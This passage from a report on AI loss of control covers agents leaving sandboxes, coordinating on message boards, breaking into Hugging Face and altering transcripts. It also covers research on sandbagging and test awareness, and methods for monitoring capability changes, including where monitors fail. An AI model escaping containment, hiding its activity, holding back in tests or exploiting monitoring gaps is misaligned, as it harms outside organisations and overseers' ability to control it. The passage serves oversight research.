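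The other case is in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which covers a model that can listen and speak. During testing, the model occasionally replied in a voice that resembled the user's without being asked. Such a model can imitate a voice from a short sample. OpenAI used that ability to produce the preset voices in its product, but did not want the model to imitate users.

OpenAI trained the model to use only the preset voices but did not remove its ability to produce others. It also added a separate program that compares the output voice with the chosen preset and cuts off the output if they don't match. According to the system card, this program caught every meaningful deviation in OpenAI's internal tests, but unintended voice generation remains a weakness of the model.

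This is the mildest of the five cases, but it is the clearest example of a lasting ability. The skill is in the weights, so every copy of the model has it, and people control it with a program that blocks its use. Few people would call that a loss of control as long as the program works.

### How long each event went undetected

| Event | Began | When people noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' first message board | 12 May 2026 | An internal team saw some of the activity around 26 May | About two weeks |
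| Intrusion into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July | At most two and a half days |
| The same intrusion, as seen from OpenAI | 11 July | OpenAI found the connection on 20 July | Nine days |
| Anthropic's incidents | April at the earliest | Anthropic identified them on 24 July | Up to about three months |
| AISI's incident | 25 July | A security alert on 28 July | Three days |
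| ROME | No published date | After repeated firewall alerts | Unknown |
| GPT-4o's imitation of voices | During testing | Before general release of the voice feature | Unknown |

OpenAI's response was worse than the two-week delay for the first message board suggests. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test that was using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the server failed on 4 July, responders found an administrator-level compromise, but incident-response leaders still did not realise how important the message board was. Tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

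OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but an earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June people had already seen alerts and decided to let the test continue.

Anthropic's incidents lasted longest because nobody was looking for them. The company began its review on 23 July and identified all three within a day, so the evidence was already in its transcripts. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

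A developer can also know about an event without disclosing it to the public. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI agents communicated through a largely dormant German-language programming wiki for roughly two months. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says that it had considered the incident similar to examples of misalignment it had already published, and that its disclosure practices need to expand.

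These delays come only from events that someone eventually found. The average for all such events is probably longer, because undiscovered events have delays that are still growing.

### Have people already lost control?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell holds that significant loss of control has already occurred, and the Hugging Face records give that view considerable support. OpenAI's agents used the internet even though the company had forbidden it. When OpenAI closed the routes it knew about, they found another within two days. They acted against other organisations between 9 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents "acting offensively without authorization". According to CyberScoop's article on the report, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much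 as security had.

Others emphasise how unusual the conditions were. The developers had turned off their filters, many of the tasks were impossible, and some prompts contained false information. AISI says that its configurations are not commercially available and that it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the techniques used against Hugging Face were familiar and that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face says in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

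The test conditions are a good reason not to expect the same conduct from a chatbot, but a much weaker reason to deny that control failed during the tests. OpenAI chose to run its agents without filters because it trusted the sandbox to contain them, but they got out. Hugging Face was also not part of any test, so its staff faced a real break-in that weekend.

Carreira's remark is about the agents' motives, which most definitions of loss of control leave out. An agent can do a lot of damage while only trying to finish a task.

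The argument from containment is stronger, since people stopped every one of these events and nobody appears to have been physically hurt. None of them qualifies under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. But the US agencies' definition of a control incident easily fits the Hugging Face intrusion and probably fits the AISI incident. Anthropic's six runs are harder to classify because the prompt told Claude to attack something.

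Much of the dispute is therefore about how long and how complete a loss has to be to count as loss of control. OpenAI lost operational control of some of its agents for about twelve days in July and then regained it. The event reached another company's production systems, so Russell's word "significant" seems fair, as long as it is not taken to mean permanent.

### Was there a new lasting capability?

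The table puts the same five questions to each case.

| Case | Did the ability change? | Did anything last? | Was it outside what people had approved? | Did the system act without instruction? | Could people limit it in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Not shown for the models; probably yes for the agents as a group | Tools, credentials and messages on servers; probably a stronger disposition in the weights | Yes | Yes | Not in time to protect Hugging Face |
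| Anthropic | No sign of it | Nothing that a later run is known to have reused | Yes, as nobody had approved attacks on real organisations | Partly, since the task was to attack | No |
| AISI | No sign of it | Accounts and files on GitHub, which later agents used | Yes | Yes | Mostly: within an hour of the alert, but three days after it began |
| ROME | No sign of it | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Only after repeated alerts |
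| GPT-4o's voice | No, the ability came with training | Yes, in the weights | The unrequested use was | Yes | Yes, by blocking the output |

None of the five cases shows that a model's own skill grew. The hacking tests were meant to measure what the models could do, and a high score would have been an ordinary result. To show a gain, investigators would need to give an earlier version of the model the same tasks under the same conditions, and none of the incident reports describes such a comparison.

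Wijk and colleagues judge that the Hugging Face agents, as a group, reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar skill probably could not have reached alone. They caution that it is hard to tell how difficult these milestones were without further experiments. Some experiments the agents ran required one agent to wreck its own run while others watched the result. The group also wrote tools, including the one for altering transcripts, and passed them on to newcomers. An agent that joined the board on 11 July could do things within minutes that it would have needed days to work out alone, if it could have worked them out at all.

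On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found secret keys and code that the earlier group of agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access. This resembles the transfer of Voyager's program library to AutoGPT, except that nobody had arranged it. Testing the second model in a clean environment would not have revealed that it could take over the server, because that ability depended partly on files another model had left on it.

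OpenAI could remove the files, keys and accounts by rebuilding its systems, but that would not remove a disposition that training had built into the weights. It moved the research model and related models into restricted storage, and stopped training and running the models derived from the research model.

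## How can investigators tell a new ability from one that was already there?

The most reliable test is to give an older version of the system the same task under the conditions in which the newer version succeeded. If the older version succeeds too, the ability isn't new. If it fails, the ability may be new, or the older version may have needed a better prompt or more attempts.

Suppose the software company's coding agent breaks out of its sandbox during a test in October. The company's test report from June mentions no escapes. That tells investigators when people noticed the ability, but there are at least four explanations for when and how it arose:

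- **It is new.** The company trained the model further over the summer, and the training changed what it can do.
- **Nobody had tested for it.** The June version could already escape, but the June tests covered bug fixes and nothing else.
- **Earlier testers failed to bring it out.** They did ask the agent to escape, but with a careless prompt, or they gave up after a few attempts.
- **Better tools supplied it.** In August the company gave the agent a debugger, and the same model can now do more.

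More than one of these can be true, and they call for different remedies. Restoring the June weights helps in the first case but not in the second, and removing the debugger helps only in the fourth.

### Swapping one component at a time

The investigators should first run the complete June and October systems on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts, the same time limit and the same scoring. They should then exchange one part at a time. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

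| Model | Tools | Escapes in 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| June | June | 0 |
| October | June | 4 |
| June | October | 6 |
| October | October | 48 |

Neither the new model nor the new tools did much alone, but together they raised the escape rate to 24%. Investigators who changed one part of the June system would conclude that neither part mattered, while those who changed one part of the October system would conclude that each was essential. Swapping parts in both directions is therefore worthwhile. An agent with five parts (model, prompt, tools, stored notes and permissions) has 32 combinations of old and new parts, but testing the two complete systems and every single swap takes only 12 of them.

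For the agents that attacked Hugging Face, investigators would also swap the shared message board. They should start each run in a fresh environment, without files left by earlier agents.

Using the same prompt for both versions isn't always fair. If engineers adjusted the prompt to suit the new model, the old one may do badly with it. Investigators can therefore add a second comparison, in which they spend equal effort finding the best prompt for each version.

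The same model can score very differently with different scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found a difference of up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds for a single model on questions that require research and tools. He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but at the harder level, the strongest Anthropic model in the test gained the most from a structured one.

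By contrast, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that scaffolds had little effect on success when it ran three open models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The scaffold mostly affected the number of tokens used. One model used twice as many per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

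These results can all be right, because the effect seems to depend on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured whether models rank in the same order under different scaffolds. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though with wide margins of error. A scaffold could also change which tasks an agent solved without raising its total score.

Small tests make this harder to judge. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by four tasks out of 15, but random variation between single trials could account for about two of those four.

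Transcripts can help explain a difference once investigators have found one. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) compared two scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that involve rerunning published research code. With one scaffold, the model got 3% of its answers by looking at a figure, and with the other it got 31% that way. An investigator who saw only the second scaffold might report that the model had learned to read graphs.

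### What tools and prompts add without a new model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put such gains on a common scale. They estimated how much more computation a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with computation C performs as well with a new technique as a model trained with C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is

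C′ / C.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys techniques for improving a model after its initial training. Most of them improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. For example, the developers of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat the much larger GPT-3 on some tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt helped as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training computation on one language benchmark, and less on others. The extra training that these techniques needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

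These figures come from other people's experiments with now-old models, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single one. The gains were also often narrow, as with a calculator, which helps with sums but not with translation. Still, the estimates suggest that a change of tools can produce a jump in ability that looks like a new generation of model. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose a safety buffer, in which developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous.

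Test results also depend on how much effort testers allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets and let them resubmit answers. It treats its results as a conservative lower bound, since the same models might have performed better with more elaborate methods. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* recommends testing models at the upper limit of their abilities.

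### How little it can take to bring out a hidden ability

If the June version fails with every prompt the investigators try, they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The best-known evidence on how well this works comes from models that researchers taught to hide their abilities.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. Because they had hidden it themselves, they knew exactly how much there was to find.

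On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good example often restored most of the hidden performance. Training on 512 examples worked little better than on four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information. Examples from one area, such as algebra, often restored performance in other areas too.

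The method worked less well with examples written by a weaker model, which restored only part of the performance however many the researchers used. They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples but requires a way to recognise right answers. This recovered most of the performance in programming. It did badly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the locked model almost never produced a correct solution to reward.

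That limitation is serious for unsanctioned capabilities, because an AI system might be able to do something that no person can, and then nobody could write a good example of it. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out than those hidden behind a password. In a small experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock.

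For the coding agent, the number of fine-tuning examples needed is a useful clue. If one example makes the June version escape as often as the October version, the June version almost certainly had most of the skill already, since one example can hardly teach it. If it takes thousands, the fine-tuning may have taught the skill. There is no clear line between the two cases, and Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that outside their artificial setting, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning reveals an existing ability or restores a lost one.

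### Models that hold back in tests

A model can also perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could detect it. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

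The second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly labeling all three honest models as sandbaggers. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to fine-tune the models, it caught the sandbagger it had missed but still misjudged three of the five.

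Fine-tuning on a single correct example restored full performance in the sandbagging models, much as Greenblatt and colleagues had found, but it also improved some honest models. A better score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that a model had been hiding something, though it does give a better estimate of what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on the test task before measuring a dangerous ability, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. They tested only ten models, including those in a trial game, and had one detecting team, so the success rates are a rough guide at best.

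Nobody trained today's commercial models to respond to a password, but a model that recognises a test could still behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in their internal activity. Models' written remarks about being tested are a poor guide to how often they notice. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. Searching the transcripts for such remarks would therefore have suggested that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

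Asking the model also has problems. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) shows that a set of questions that works for one model may not work for another, which makes it harder to compare an old version with a new one.

This could mislead investigators about when an ability appeared. An agent might hold back in June because it recognised the test, then escape in October in a setting that looked real, and it would seem to have gained the ability over the summer. This possibility is worth checking, but it isn't a common explanation, because most of the evidence so far shows that models behave more *safely* when they think they're being tested, and few studies show them scoring lower on skills.

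### Why no successes in 50 trials doesn't show absence

Suppose the June version escapes in none of 50 attempts and the October version in five of 50, under identical conditions. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the version made no difference. In that case the five successes could have fallen anywhere among the 100 attempts, and the chance that all five fell in October's half is

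C(50, 5) / C(100, 5) ≈ 0.028,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Doubling this, to allow for an equally large difference in the other direction, gives a two-sided p of about 0.056. With six successes in October it is about 0.027. By the usual threshold of 0.05, one extra escape turns "no significant change" into "significant change", which is a good reason not to rely heavily on the threshold. A company worried about escapes should take five seriously.

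The June result also says less than it seems to. If the June version had a true success rate of r, it would fail 50 times in a row with probability (1 − r)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%.

If the June version of a model never escaped in 50 test attempts, the one-sided upper 95% confidence limit on its success rate would be about 5.8%. A version that escaped once in every 50 attempts on average would have about a 36% chance of completing the same test without escaping. To bring the limit below 1%, testers would need 299 attempts, all of them failures.

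Even 299 failures are evidence only about the prompt and tools that the testers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that it is difficult to show that a model lacks an ability, because an untried prompt might bring it out. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes brought out abilities long after a model's release. A careful report would therefore give the upper limit and the test conditions, and would not say that the June version "could not" escape.

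The calculation assumes 50 independent attempts at one task. If the testers instead tried each version once on the same 50 tasks, they should compare the results task by task with McNemar's test, which Taylor and colleagues used to check that their sandbaggers were underperforming. The exact form of that test gives p of about 0.063 for five successes and 0.031 for six.

Investigators should leave the escape that started the investigation out of October's total. They are running the trials because it happened, so counting it would bias the comparison towards finding a change. They should also be wary of false alarms if they test many abilities at once. With 100 abilities that haven't changed, a threshold of 0.05 could produce up to about five.

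### The claim that a Google model taught itself Bengali

In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* showed a Google AI system answering questions in Bengali. The presenter said the system had adapted "on its own" to a language it was not trained to know. James Manyika, a Google vice president, said that after very little prompting in Bengali, "it can now translate all of Bengali". CBS, which makes the programme, told The Daily Beast that the system was PaLM, the model behind Google's chatbot Bard.

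According to BuzzFeed News, Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, replied that Google's paper on PaLM listed Bengali in the training data. Bengali made up 0.026% of the total. PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, so if the percentage refers to tokens, about 200 million of them were Bengali. The linguist Emily Bender asked how anyone could have tested a claim about "all of Bengali," an objection AIwire (2023) also reported.

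Google answered that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. It said its claim was that PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages and that nobody had trained it to translate between them. That claim is more reasonable, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had gone further at a conference in 2022, saying that PaLM had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English".

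A month after the broadcast, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reported a search of PaLM's training data that contradicted him. The search found 826,933 passages in Bengali and 43,046 pairs of matching Bengali and English texts. An automatic method picked out the pairs, so some may be poor translations, but it is very unlikely that all are. People had put the texts online for their own reasons, and PaLM had learned from them without anyone at Google planning it.

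To find out how much such texts matter, Briakou and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the translation pairs. Removing the pairs made a model with one billion parameters much worse at translating widely used languages into English, but made less difference to a model with eight billion. PaLM has 540 billion, so it might have learned to translate quite well from separate texts in each language, as Google suggested, but nobody repeated the experiment at that size or reported results for Bengali alone.

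Their results also show how prompting can create the impression of a new skill. They asked PaLM to translate from English into Bengali and scored its output from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference translation. The model's weights were the same in every test. When the prompt named the target language in English, PaLM scored 27.8 and often answered in the wrong language. It scored 43.5 when the prompt used the Bengali word for "Bengali", and about 47 when it was given five sample translations.

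The broadcast was therefore wrong about both where the ability came from and when the model acquired it. PaLM learned Bengali during training, and prompting only revealed it. The ability may still have been unsanctioned in the sense used here, since nobody at Google appears to have specified Bengali translation in advance.

### The dispute over ChatGPT and prime numbers

In July 2023, many ChatGPT users suspected that it was getting worse, and a study seemed to confirm this. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first version, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, as Scientific American reported in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

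All 500 numbers in the first test were prime. The critical essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes a second test with 500 composite numbers, which are products of smaller whole numbers. The March version called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. Neither version was working out the answer. The March version listed the possible divisors but answered without trying them. OpenAI had apparently changed which way the model guessed, and this looked like a collapse in skill because the first test had only one correct answer.

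Chen and colleagues then revised their paper to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, but the 84% is weak evidence that the March version could test for primes. The composites were much easier than those used by the critics, who had left out numbers with any factor below 30. In the revised test's range, 1,000 to 20,000, about two thirds of composites are even or end in 5. Someone who called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84% by looking only at the last digit. The score doesn't show whether the March version used this shortcut.

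The revised paper does contain good evidence of a change in behaviour. Chen and colleagues asked both versions to think step by step. The March version did, and its accuracy was 84.0% with this instruction and 59.6% without it. The June version did not follow the instruction and replied with a single word, so its accuracy was 51% either way. To find out whether the June version had lost an ability, testers would need to get it to write out its working, perhaps by showing it a worked example, and then give both versions composite numbers without small factors.

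GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction, rising from 49.6% to 76.2%. Someone tracking only that model might have concluded that it had learned to recognise primes.

The critics' case has a weakness too. They argued that a model's capabilities come from the long first stage of training, so later fine-tuning should change its behaviour but leave its abilities much the same. Experiments with reinforcement learning on puzzles have since suggested that later training can add abilities, and presumably it could damage them too. The critics showed that there was no good evidence that GPT-4 had lost an ability, but they didn't rule out that it had.

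The distinction did little to help people who had built products on GPT-4. A program that relied on the March version's step-by-step answers would stop working in June, regardless of what the model could still do with a different prompt.

### Records to keep before anything surprising happens

Investigators cannot make any of these comparisons if the old version is gone. OpenAI kept the March and June versions available during the dispute, so the critics could check the study within days, but it maintained such copies for only a few months. Willison (2023) thought the lack of release notes might be the most important part of the story, because customers could not find out what OpenAI had changed.

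A company that wants to be able to date an ability later should keep:

- a copy of each model that still runs, or a supplier's written promise to keep that exact version available;
- the prompts, tools, stored notes and permissions, saved separately so that investigators can swap them;
- the test tasks, including some that it never publishes, because a newer model may have trained on public ones;
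- complete transcripts of the failures as well as the successes, with the number of attempts and the limits on time and tokens;
- the scoring program, so that investigators can mark old answers by new rules;
- a description of the prompts and training that testers tried without success.

People tend to leave out details of how testers tried to bring out an ability, although a failed test means little without them. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without these details, a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test set-up.

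The company should also decide in advance how large a difference it will count as a change, just as the maker of the patient monitor had to set its pass marks before testing. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering such plans before an evaluation and reporting the results afterwards.

If the old model is no longer available, investigators can still read its transcripts. Suppose the June transcripts show that the coding agent found the flaw in the sandbox and wrote most of a working escape, but ran out of time. The October escape would then look much more like an old ability given more time than like a new ability. If the June transcripts contain no sign of this, the question will probably stay open.

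## What monitoring can detect an unapproved change in capability?

Every monitoring method observes a capability indirectly, through something that may change along with it, such as a file, a test score, the wording of answers, the numbers inside the model or the system's actions. A company that watches only its agent's actions may therefore miss an ability in the weights until the agent first uses it.

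### Integrity checks

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. With SHA-256, a common standard, changing one comma in the file produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. A company can record the hash of every file when a manager approves a release, store the list where the agent can't write to it, and recompute the hashes every night. A mismatch means that a file has changed since its approval.

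The method requires access to the files. The retailer can check its refund agent's prompt, tools and saved code this way. If it rents the model over the internet, it can't check the weights and has to rely on the developer to check them.

Hashes also help after an incident. According to the National Law Review, the US agencies' October 2026 guidance recommends rebuilding from verified baselines of the weights, the code around the model, the tool settings and the container images (packaged copies of software). A company without earlier hashes would struggle to show that its backup was the version it had approved.

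Stored memory is harder to check because it is supposed to change. The refund agent writes notes every day, so a hash of its whole memory would never match an earlier one. The retailer could instead hash each note separately and keep a list of the hashes of reviewed notes. It could then immediately find every unreviewed note, including those that taught the agent to issue refunds. But a reviewer who read those notes one at a time might well have found nothing wrong with any of them.

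Permissions can also grow in small steps. Carlucci and colleagues describe automated tests that keep settings such as file access and bandwidth constant and flag code changes that would alter them. They also point out that code reviewers evaluate individual changes rather than their cumulative effect. A company can reduce this problem by comparing current permissions with those it originally approved, as well as with the previous day's.

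An integrity check can't reveal an unknown ability inside an approved file. If the coding agent could already leave its sandbox when the manager approved it, its weights will still match their recorded hash every night. A mismatch also doesn't show how important a change is, since rewording a comment and adding a payment tool both produce one.

### Scheduled capability tests

A scheduled test gives the system the same tasks at regular intervals and compares the results with a baseline. Unlike a hash, it can detect an ability even when the file has not changed, but only if its tasks cover that ability.

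The retailer should test a copy of the whole deployed agent, with its current notes and tools, connected to a simulated payment system. If it tests the model alone, it will miss a refund procedure in the agent's notes.

Most routine tests check for decline, such as wrong answers about deliveries. To detect growth in capability, the retailer also needs to test the agent on tasks it should fail. It could start with tasks the agent must be unable to do, such as refunding the same order twice, and add anything else the agent's account has permission to do. If the retailer runs these tests weekly, it should find a new ability that they cover within about a week, provided that the testers can get the agent to show it.

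Practitioners report several difficulties with such testing. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops the agency held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops included experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 people from outside government. The report identifies a lack of tools for systematically comparing models, a shortage of reliable answer sets, and a need for performance baselines and for thresholds that trigger corrective action. It also lists the difficulty of detecting gradual drift and the work of tracking performance over long periods.

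The threshold is easier to set for a forbidden ability than for ordinary performance. If an agent has never issued a refund in testing, a single refund is worth investigating, whereas a drop in correct answers from 91% to 89% might be noise.

Choosing the tasks is harder. Workshop participants mentioned the "streetlight effect", in which people search where data are easy to get. Ready-made tests exist for programming and arithmetic, so a company is likely to measure those skills well. The retailer would first have to suspect that the agent can talk customers out of returning things, then write its own test for that ability.

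### Statistical comparison of outputs

A customer who can't inspect a model's weights can still compare its answers over time to detect changes. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so one new answer is weak evidence of a change. The customer has to compare two sets of answers and judge whether both could have come from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. Let y and y′ be two answers from the original model, P, and z and z′ two answers from the model under test, Q, all to the same prompt. If k measures how similar two answers are, the distance is

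MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

Their preferred k counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. Suppose that, on average, two answers from the original model match in 10% of positions, two from the new model match in 12%, and an answer from the original matches one from the new model in 9.5%. The distance is then 0.10 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.095 = 0.03. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

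To test whether a distance of 0.03 could be due to chance, the tester can mix the two collections, split them at random, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. If only a few of the random splits give a distance as large as the real one, the models probably differ.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered, for example by storing the weights less precisely or adding a hidden watermark to the text. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it detected the alterations in a median of 77.4% of trials, at a false alarm rate of 5%. They also fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on programming examples and tested it on passages from Wikipedia. After a single pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, so a tester doesn't always need to guess which skill someone has trained.

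They then audited 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, spending less than $1 on each audit. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of the weights Meta had published. One provider's version of the eight-billion-parameter model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

Two versions of a model can produce different outputs and still have the same ability. On a set of programming problems, the measured distance between versions' outputs accounted for only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between them. Some versions gave very different answers but were about equally bad at the task.

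*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three unofficial resellers of commercial models and found that one reseller's GPT-5 differed significantly from OpenAI's on both mathematics and science questions. The paper also warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts that the tester used.

Newer methods are much cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes one that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to its most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly between identical requests, partly because other customers' requests are processed at the same time, so the researchers average them over several requests and compare the averages with earlier ones.

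Tests of the method used 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. The table gives the method's AUC, the probability that a changed model produces a larger difference than an unchanged one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
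| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It also reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas Model Equality Testing needed half of them to be removed. The researchers designed these alterations themselves and made many of them very small, which helps explain why Model Equality Testing did worse here than in its original evaluation. All three methods had trouble detecting fine-tuning that adds a small adapter to the model. This weakness matters because SEAL, the method by which a model writes its own training material, stored its updates in adapters.

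The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company offers a model) every hour for more than four months. They found nine likely changes at the 14 endpoints run by the provider Fireworks, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year. Another provider, Chutes, averaged 0.8. These figures include changes in hardware and software as well as in the models, because the method does not distinguish between them.

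Only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, return the probabilities that the method needs. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore developed a method that uses only the answers. It relies on prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. A model chooses token i with probability

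P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the model's score for the token and T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. If two scores are equal, each token appears half the time. Suppose that an update raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its share rises to only 50.25%, which is almost impossible to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, its share rises to more than 99.99%, so a few requests are enough to reveal the change.

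The tester finds these prompts by sending random ones three times each at the lowest temperature and keeping those whose answers vary between tries. For most commercial services, this takes fewer than 1,500 requests. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best one that uses only the model's answers. It has been tried on 131 endpoints.

Such monitoring might have helped in 2025, when infrastructure faults at Anthropic made Claude's answers worse. According to the same paper, the faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

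Comparing outputs gives a customer much the same information as hashing weights would. It can detect that the model has changed, but it can't identify a new ability or detect one that was there from the start. It also misses changes in an agent's notes if the test prompts go directly to the model, but if they go through the whole agent, ordinary new notes may cause constant alarms.

### Comparison of model internals

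A developer with two versions of a model can also compare their activations, the long lists of numbers each version computes as it processes the same text. The simplest method is to subtract the old version's activations from the new version's and average the result over many texts. If the difference points in a consistent direction, researchers can look for the texts that produce it most strongly, or add the average difference to the old version's activations and see how its answers change.

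A crosscoder gives a more detailed comparison. It is a small separate network that learns to describe both models' activations with one shared list of features, which ideally correspond to recognisable patterns such as computer code or apologies. For model M reading text x, it approximates the activations as

a_M(x) ≈ b_M + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,M.

Here fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is present in the text, dᵢ,M is the direction that represents the feature in model M, and b_M is a constant for that model. Both models share the same strengths, but the directions can differ. If a feature's direction is long in the new model and close to zero in the old one, the training may have added that feature. In the coding agent, researchers might find a new feature that responds to descriptions of sandbox settings, then test whether the agent can escape its sandbox.

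The feature would be a reason to test for an ability rather than proof of one. It might mean the agent has become better at escaping, or only that its training included more text about sandboxes. Crosscoder training can also make a feature that both models share seem to belong to only one. A comparison on everyday text may miss a mechanism that operates only in rare situations.

Access to a model's internal activity is most useful to people who already know what to look for. Nanda and colleagues could trace how a network developed a method of addition before its test results improved, but only after they had worked out how the finished network added. The detecting team in Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game could also examine internal activity, but still misjudged most of the models.

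Access to training data also seems to matter. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Training data can also suggest what to look for when the target is an ability, though finding an ability is a different task from finding an objective.

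Most customers and outside evaluators have access to neither the model's weights nor the data. NIST's report lists this lack of direct visibility as a gap affecting every kind of monitoring and cites a growing consensus that rigorous evaluation requires access to model internals.

### Records of what agents do

Logs of an agent's actions are the most familiar kind of monitoring, and the US agencies' guidance concentrates on them. An operator should first define each agent's security boundary and which actions fall within its task. Without a stated scope, the retailer's staff might see a refund in the log and assume someone had approved it.

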